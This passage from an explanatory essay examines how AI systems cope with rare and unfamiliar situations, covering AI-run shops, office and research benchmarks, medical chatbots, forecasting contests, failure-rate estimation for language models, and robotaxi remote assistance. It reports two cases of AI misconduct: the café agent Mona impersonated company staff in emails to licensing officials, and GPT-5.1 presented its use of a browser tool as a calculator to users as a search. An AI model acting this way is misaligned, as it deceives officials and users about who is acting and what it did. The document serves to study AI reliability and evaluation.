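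Mona's orders also show that an agent can complete purchases and still buy badly. Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* forecasters pictured an agent that gets lost on a website and fails to book a flight. Mona's orders reached its suppliers, but it placed ten with one of them in 48 hours and wasted $106 on delivery, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. A test that only checks whether an order went through would miss this waste. The same article reports that Mona impersonated Andon Labs employees in emails to alcohol licensing officials.

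The café took in more than $5,700 in its first weeks, but less than $5,000 remained of a budget of over $21,000, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human* (2026). Much of the money went on one-off set-up costs. By November, those costs were a weaker explanation for the café's poor finances. Most days still brought fewer than ten purchases, and running Mona often cost as much as the day's revenue or more, according to Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026).

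Losses alone are weak evidence about AI, since many new shops run by people also lose money, and nobody opened a matching boutique with a human manager. The experimenters also had aims besides profit. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) quotes a worker at Andon Market as saying, "We're not pushing sales". The specific errors, such as buying eggs for a kitchen that can't cook them, are better evidence because a competent manager would rarely make them.

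In a newer Andon Labs experiment, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models think up their own online businesses instead of running a shop, and try to make a profit from the public. In early December 2026, the company listed 15 of these businesses, including one that sells funeral programmes and one with a Christmas theme. They had made 12 sales in total, and ten of them had made none. All 15 had lost money, though the losses were small, from $18 to $503 each and $2,742 altogether.

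Demand probably explains much of the contrast with the simulation. A simulated vending machine has built-in customers, whose purchases depend on the price, the weather and the season, whereas a new website has no visitors until its owner finds some. Choosing a product that strangers want is also more open-ended than stocking a machine, and the agent gets no supplier's reply or error message to show where it went wrong. However, these businesses haven't had long to find customers, and most online start-ups run by people would also struggle to make early sales.

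### Office work

Office work has fewer adversaries, but clients leave much of what they want unstated. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses 240 real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and video. Human judges compare an agent's work with the work the client originally paid for and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. When the benchmark appeared in October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. Models have since improved so much that this figure is useful only as a baseline, but it shows that an agent could do well on benchmarks with automatic checks and still fail on nearly all whole commissions.

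More recently, in November 2026, OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed 46% of its staff's research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March, counting tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The odds of success rose about 2.9-fold in seven months, from 0.30 to 0.85. On METR's success curve, that corresponds to time horizons doubling about every four months, close to the faster rates reported for software. At least inside an AI company, agents seem to be improving as quickly on real requests from colleagues as on benchmark tasks.

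Researchers chose which tasks to give the agent. If they learned between March and October which tasks suit it, the success rate would rise even if the model had not improved. If they began giving it harder tasks, the figures would understate the improvement. In either case, someone still needs to check the work of an agent that fails more than half the time.

Success also varied greatly with the kind of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Both are technical jobs in the same company, so the difference fits the gradual view, in which reliability arrives in one kind of work at a time. But monitoring is easy while a run goes normally, and the overall 79% rate doesn't show how often the agents caught an unusual fault.

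### Diagnosing a case and advising a patient

In medicine, AI performance depends heavily on who supplies the information. Microsoft published a study in Science in October 2026 in which its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before naming a disease. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% correctly, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

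MAI-DxO's lead over the physicians is larger on the harder cases, because its accuracy hardly differed between the two sets while the physicians did worse on the hard one. If rare diseases were what limited medical AI, its lead should have shrunk on those cases. MAI-DxO's accuracy probably did not fall much because diseases that most generalists never see in practice still appear in textbooks and case reports, so they are rare in a clinic but not in the training data. General practitioners also refer such cases to specialists, who might have scored much higher.

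A trial led by researchers at the University of Oxford had a much less encouraging result with members of the public. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, and 1,298 people in Britain each had to decide what might be wrong and whether to stay at home, see a doctor or call an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use, such as a search engine.

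When given the scenarios directly, the chatbots identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same chatbots identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%, which was no better than the control group.

Most of the chatbots' knowledge was lost in their conversations with participants. Participants often left out important symptoms, and when a chatbot did suggest the right condition, participants didn't always include it in their answers. Small differences in wording could also have large effects. Two people described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and a chatbot told one to go to hospital and the other to lie down in a dark room.

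These results are compatible with Microsoft's because a simulated case draws on a complete record, while a worried person may not know which details matter. A high score on complete cases is therefore weak evidence of how well the same model would advise the public. The Oxford chatbots are also several generations old. A system like MAI-DxO that chooses its own questions should uncover some of the symptoms patients leave out, though it would still depend on them to understand the advice and act on it. The natural next experiment is to repeat the trial with such a system.

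The Oxford trial suggests that an input can be unfamiliar even when the illness is common and well covered in the model's training. People give descriptions that are partial, out of order and mixed with irrelevant worries, and training on textbook cases doesn't cover the many ways they describe a disease.

### Forecasting events that have not happened

One advantage of forecasting contests as a test is that nobody can train a model on outcomes that haven't happened yet. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections. A stronger claim, consistent with the view that rare events limit AI, is that AI will stay poor at predicting rare, surprising events because past data contains so few examples of them.

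On average, AI has quickly caught up with human forecasters. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest run by the forecasting site Metaculus. It was the first time an AI had won. Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In spring 2025, the professionals led by about 20 points. On questions from May to August 2026, they led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie.

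So far, the bots have matched the professional team without beating it, which is consistent with the prediction in *AI as Normal Technology*. Many contest questions are also about familiar processes, such as whether a price will exceed some level or a parliament will pass a bill by a certain date. In the weather experiments, too, models handled new outcomes of familiar processes better than other kinds of novelty.

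A forecaster's average score is a poor measure of how well it predicts surprising events. Suppose a contest includes 50 questions about unrelated events, each with a 2% chance of happening. One forecaster correctly puts every chance at 2%, and another puts them all at 0.5%. There is a 36% probability that none of the events happens, in which case the second forecaster scores slightly better on every question. Its overconfidence lowers its score only when a surprising event happens, and a season of ordinary questions may include few of those.

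Scoring bots and people only on the questions that ended in a surprise favours anyone who habitually predicts disaster. A fairer comparison would select questions about events that informed people thought unlikely when the contest opened, include all of them whether or not the events happened, and check whether events that a bot rated at 2% occurred about 2% of the time. The overall Metaculus results don't provide that comparison. They are evidence against AI being generally bad at anticipating new events, but they don't show whether it has caught up with people on the most surprising ones.

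## Estimating, detecting and handing over rare events

An AI system might be dependable without handling every rare event, just as a forecaster can be useful without knowing which unlikely event will happen, as long as its probabilities are right. The AI system's developers would need to know roughly how often it will fail, the system would need to notice when it is in trouble, and someone else would need to be able to take over in time.

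### Testing dangerous conditions more often

Ordinary tests consist mostly of uneventful cases. With *importance sampling*, testers choose dangerous conditions more often than they occur in real use, then give those results less weight to correct for this. If a situation x has probability p(x) in real use and q(x) in the test, each failure in it counts as p(x)/q(x) of a failure. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* illustrates the method with a car following another that may brake suddenly.

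Suppose the car ahead brakes hard at close range on one trip in 1,000, and the system crashes in 1% of those cases, or once in 100,000 trips. A simulation of 10,000 ordinary trips has a 90% chance of containing no crash. If testers instead put hard braking into half of those trips, they should see about 50 crashes. Hard braking is then 500 times as common as in real traffic, so each crash counts as 1/500 of a crash. The 50 crashes count as 0.1 of a crash in 10,000 trips, which gives the correct rate of one in 100,000. Ordinary simulation would need about five million trips to produce as many crashes.

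The method's main weakness is that it can miss hazards the testers didn't think of. Even if none of the other 5,000 trips ends in a crash, testers can be 95% confident only that fewer than one in about 1,700 trips without hard braking would end in one. That limit is 60 times the rate they have just estimated, so a hazard they missed could easily cause more crashes than the one they tested.

DNV, which certifies ships and industrial systems, uses a statistical model to find where safe behaviour turns unsafe and concentrates its tests there. This gives an upper limit on the failure rate at a chosen confidence level. DNV acknowledges that the limit is valid only if the simulator resembles the real system and the testers have the real frequencies right.

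Language models have another source of rare failures, because the same request can produce a different answer each time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small models whose developers had trained them to refuse. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 attempts.

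To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, the researchers altered the model's internal activity so that it misbehaved more often, then reweighted the results to correct for this. They could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, 10 to 20 times fewer than simple repetition would need. But even an innocent rewording of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one request is unreliable for similar ones.

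### From a small test to a large deployment

A developer may test a model on 1,000 requests and then release it to users who send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, Jones, Tong and colleagues try to predict misbehavior at that larger scale. For each test request, they measure the probability that the model misbehaves, even when that probability is low. They examine how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of requests grows.

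If Q(n) is the highest probability to expect among n requests, they assume that −log Q(n) falls as a power of n. In this invented example, the exponent shrinks by a third each time the number of requests grows tenfold:

| Requests | Highest probability of misbehaviour | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶, or 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
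| 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test. They tried it on requests for help with making dangerous substances, using 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases, and in 72% of cases over a wider range of test sizes. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. A factor of ten is the difference between 99.9% and 99.99% reliability, so developers can use these forecasts to spot a serious problem but not to certify that a model meets a precise target.

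The forecasts also assume that users will send the same kinds of requests as the testers did. Jones and colleagues did not study distribution shift, and they note that attackers may adapt and that ordinary users may find new uses for a model. Like importance sampling, their method therefore does not cover hazards that nobody has thought to include.

Test cases taken from real use can include hazards nobody has listed. OpenAI replays past conversations up to a certain point, has a new model write the next reply, and checks the result. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) explains that evaluators then don't have to anticipate every type of failure. The company used about 1.3 million conversations, and its estimates of how often models would misbehave were off by a median factor of 1.5, according to *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk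 Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026). The largest errors were around a factor of ten.

The replays also contained a new misbehaviour: GPT-5.1 used a browser tool as a calculator but presented this to users as a search. Replaying real use can therefore reveal failures that nobody predicted, if past users created the situations that cause them. The method is hardest to apply to agents, because the simulation has to recreate any files or websites the agent might change. It also can't reliably detect behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, AlgeriaTech reports. In a service with a billion messages a day, behaviour at that rate would occur 5,000 times a day.

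Researchers can find rarer behaviour by searching in stages. They take the worst tenth of a set of results, generate variations that are at least as bad, and keep the worst tenth of those. Three rounds reach behaviour with a probability of one in 1,000. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used this approach, with as few as 200 runs, to estimate how often models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long answers. Their estimates varied greatly with the method of generating prompts, and the researchers warn against reading them as rates in real use.

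### Noticing an unfamiliar input

A company may accurately estimate that its system will fail ten times a day without knowing which inputs will cause the failures. To help identify them, developers can add an *out-of-distribution detector*, a program that scores how much an input differs from the training data. One type hides part of an image and uses a second model, trained only on familiar images, to fill in the gap. A poor match between the filled-in part and the original suggests that the scene is unfamiliar. For example, the second model might fill a gap in an image of a flooded street with dry asphalt.

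Such detectors can also catch faults inside a system. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a program that calculates temperatures in Celsius for a system that expects Fahrenheit.

False alarms are a serious problem because dangerous scenes are rare. Suppose one scene in 10,000 is dangerously unfamiliar, and a detector flags 95% of those scenes and 1% of all others. In a million scenes, it raises 95 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct.

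An unfamiliar input also doesn't always lead to a mistake. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, propose showing a human operator some of an agent's internal workings with each alert, so that the operator can judge whether the agent is adapting or failing. They describe a design but report no test results. The design would work only if the information shown reflected what determined the agent's behaviour, and experiments on driving models suggest that it doesn't always.

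A less demanding option is to use the system's own confidence. A system is *calibrated* if, for example, it is right 90% of the time when it is 90% confident. But a system that is calibrated on familiar inputs can still be badly overconfident on unfamiliar ones. Suppose a program that labels roads as dry or wet calculates a score s for each image and converts it into a probability of "wet" using 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A typical wet road scores 3, which gives 95%. If the score rises in proportion to the amount of water, a flood with three times as much scores 9, and the program gives it the same label as an ordinary wet road, with 99.99% confidence. The program has no label for "neither", and its confidence grows as the image becomes less like those it was trained on.

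Average calibration can hide overconfidence in unfamiliar situations. Suppose a system is always 99% confident, and is right 99% of the time in familiar scenes but only half the time in unfamiliar ones, which make up one scene in 1,000. Its overall accuracy is 98.95%, so a test of average calibration would show almost no error.

In the Princeton tests, the best language-model agent at telling its own successes from its failures scored 0.75, where guessing scores 0.5. If an agent with that score failed 20% of its tasks, and its confidence levels formed one bell curve for successes and another, equally wide, for failures, handing over the fifth of tasks it was least confident about would catch about 45% of the failures. The agent would still fail about 14% of the tasks it kept.

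Noticing a problem also has to lead to the right response, which it did not do in the San Antonio flood.

### Four conditions for handing over

Koopman describes today's robotaxi as a hybrid, in which a computer does most of the driving and people supply common sense when it runs into trouble. He argues that this is safe only if four conditions hold:

1. The car knows when to ask for help.
2. The helper understands the scene.
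3. The helper has enough time and control to solve the problem.
4. The helper's answer is right.

He considers the first condition a huge technical challenge, because a car that confidently mistakes a flood for a wet road won't request help. The second can require information about earlier events that a live picture doesn't show. A helper who sees someone lying in the road needs to know whether the car hit them or they tripped, and may also need to know that the car passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back. The helper can take tens of seconds to understand a complicated scene, while traffic keeps moving.

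Companies give their remote staff different amounts of control. Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo's staff only give advice, which the car can reject. Waymo's February 2026 letter to Markey describes one exception, a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car off a fast road at two miles an hour. At the time, Waymo's staff had used the tool only in training.

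Markey's report emphasises the connection delay, which Waymo puts at about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. At 40 miles an hour, a car travels about 4.5 metres in 250 milliseconds, but nearly 180 metres in the ten seconds a person might need to understand the scene. A car therefore has to be able to stay safe while it waits, whichever centre answers. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, says a truck without an answer would pull off the road or make some other safe manoeuvre.

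The fourth condition was not met when the assistant in Michigan gave a Waymo the wrong answer about a school bus in Austin. In his report, Markey asks whether a slow connection or the lack of an American driving licence was to blame, but the assistant's location makes both unlikely. His doubt that cars can always reject bad advice is more convincing. A car that queries an assistant about whether a bus is signalling may have no other way to find out, so it cannot easily check the answer.

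### What Waymo's remote staff cost

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). About half its remote staff are in the Philippines and the rest are in Arizona and Michigan. They respond to requests from any car instead of watching particular ones. Each request goes to someone who is free, who usually deals with it in seconds. Tasks range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path round an obstacle. A team based in the United States handles collisions and emergencies.

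Waymo was providing 400,000 rides a week, so these figures amount to just under two minutes of staff time per ride, or about 90 cents at an assumed cost of $30 an hour. Its cars drove about ten miles per ride, including empty trips, and a human driver averaging 20 miles an hour would need half an hour to cover that distance. Remote assistance is therefore cheap compared with employing drivers, although Waymo also needs mechanics, cleaners and roadside crews.

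A small staff can serve a large fleet because cars rarely all need help at once. Suppose each car needs an answer every five miles and each answer takes 30 seconds. Waymo's fleet drove about 24,000 miles in an average hour, so about 40 requests would be open at any moment. If the requests are independent, the chance of having more than 70 open at once is less than one in 100,000.

### When the whole fleet needs help

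A power cut, flood or earthquake breaks the assumption of independence. Suppose 1,000 cars are in a city where the traffic lights have failed, and each car reaches a dark junction and asks for help after every two minutes of driving. If each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 staff can answer 140 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer about once every seven minutes. It drives for two of those minutes and waits for the other five. At any moment, about 720 of the 1,000 cars are standing still, many of them at junctions. Waymo would need at least 200 staff to prevent the queue, even if no other city needed help.

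Requests overwhelmed Waymo's staff in a similar way during the San Francisco power cut. Cars running the same software also tend to fail together. In *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Koopman told Yoshida that even if 98% of 1,000 cars handled a dark junction correctly, 20 would not. He wants San Francisco to hold a full earthquake rehearsal with robotaxis on the streets, because he thinks only a live trial can show which assumptions are wrong. American airports have to hold full-scale emergency exercises every three years.

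When many cars need help for the same reason, a company can sometimes help them all at once. If the power fails across a district, for example, one message to every car can replace hundreds of separate answers. Waymo's software update after the San Francisco power cut works on this principle. Companies can also reduce demand for help. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it makes fewer cars available when its remote staff are overstretched. That helps if problems build up gradually, but less if a thousand cars are already on the road when the power fails.

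### Slowing down to buy time

People also encounter new situations, and usually have nobody to call for help. They often slow down, as Koopman did when he saw the dog, to give themselves time to work out what to do. A driver at 40 miles an hour reaches an object 60 metres away in 3.4 seconds. At 20 miles an hour, the driver has 6.7 seconds and needs a quarter of the braking distance.

An automated car could likewise ease off for a few seconds whenever its detector raised an alarm, which would make false alarms much less disruptive. If 99% of alarms are false, sending them all to a person could overwhelm the staff, but easing off briefly causes little delay. Similarly, a software agent that is unsure about an order can save a draft instead of paying.

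But slowing down can also be dangerous. A car that brakes for no visible reason may be hit from behind, and one that stops at a dark junction may block an ambulance. Choosing a safe way to wait requires some understanding of the situation, so caution cannot entirely replace understanding. People also fail at this, as when five human drivers passed the same school bus in Austin.

### Whether better models will need less help

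According to the transfer view, the need for human helpers is temporary, because a model with enough common sense could handle most of the situations in which it now asks for help. There is little public evidence on this. All seven companies that Markey asked, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, refused to disclose how often their cars receive help. Waymo wrote only that improvements have "materially reduced" requests per mile, and that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before a person answers.

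Even a published fall in requests for help could mean either that the cars can handle more situations or that they have become more confident without becoming more accurate. To tell which, outsiders would need to know how often a car requested help before a failure and how often it didn't. The figures for delivery and household robots have the same weakness, because they give the share of distance or time without help but not whether the robots requested it when they should have.

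Waymo's growth will test the claim. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) reports that the company had 4,000 to 4,500 cars by October 2026 and planned to increase the fleet fivefold. If the distance driven also grows fivefold, requests per mile will have to fall by 80% for the same number of staff to handle them. But driving in new places may increase requests per mile. *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (The Star, 2026) reports that the cars keep running into unexpected situations as the service spreads to more cities.

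Better cars could also leave a company less prepared for a disaster. If requests per mile fell tenfold in the earlier example, 15 staff would be enough on a normal day. But if cars still needed as much help at dark junctions, a power cut affecting 1,000 cars would leave about 94% of them waiting at any moment, compared with 72% with 70 staff. Companies would need to base staffing partly on the worst day they expect, not just on average demand.

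A second AI model could replace some of the human helpers and answer requests from thousands of cars at once. But like the AI manager in Anthropic's shop, it would be a poor check if it shared the first model's weaknesses.
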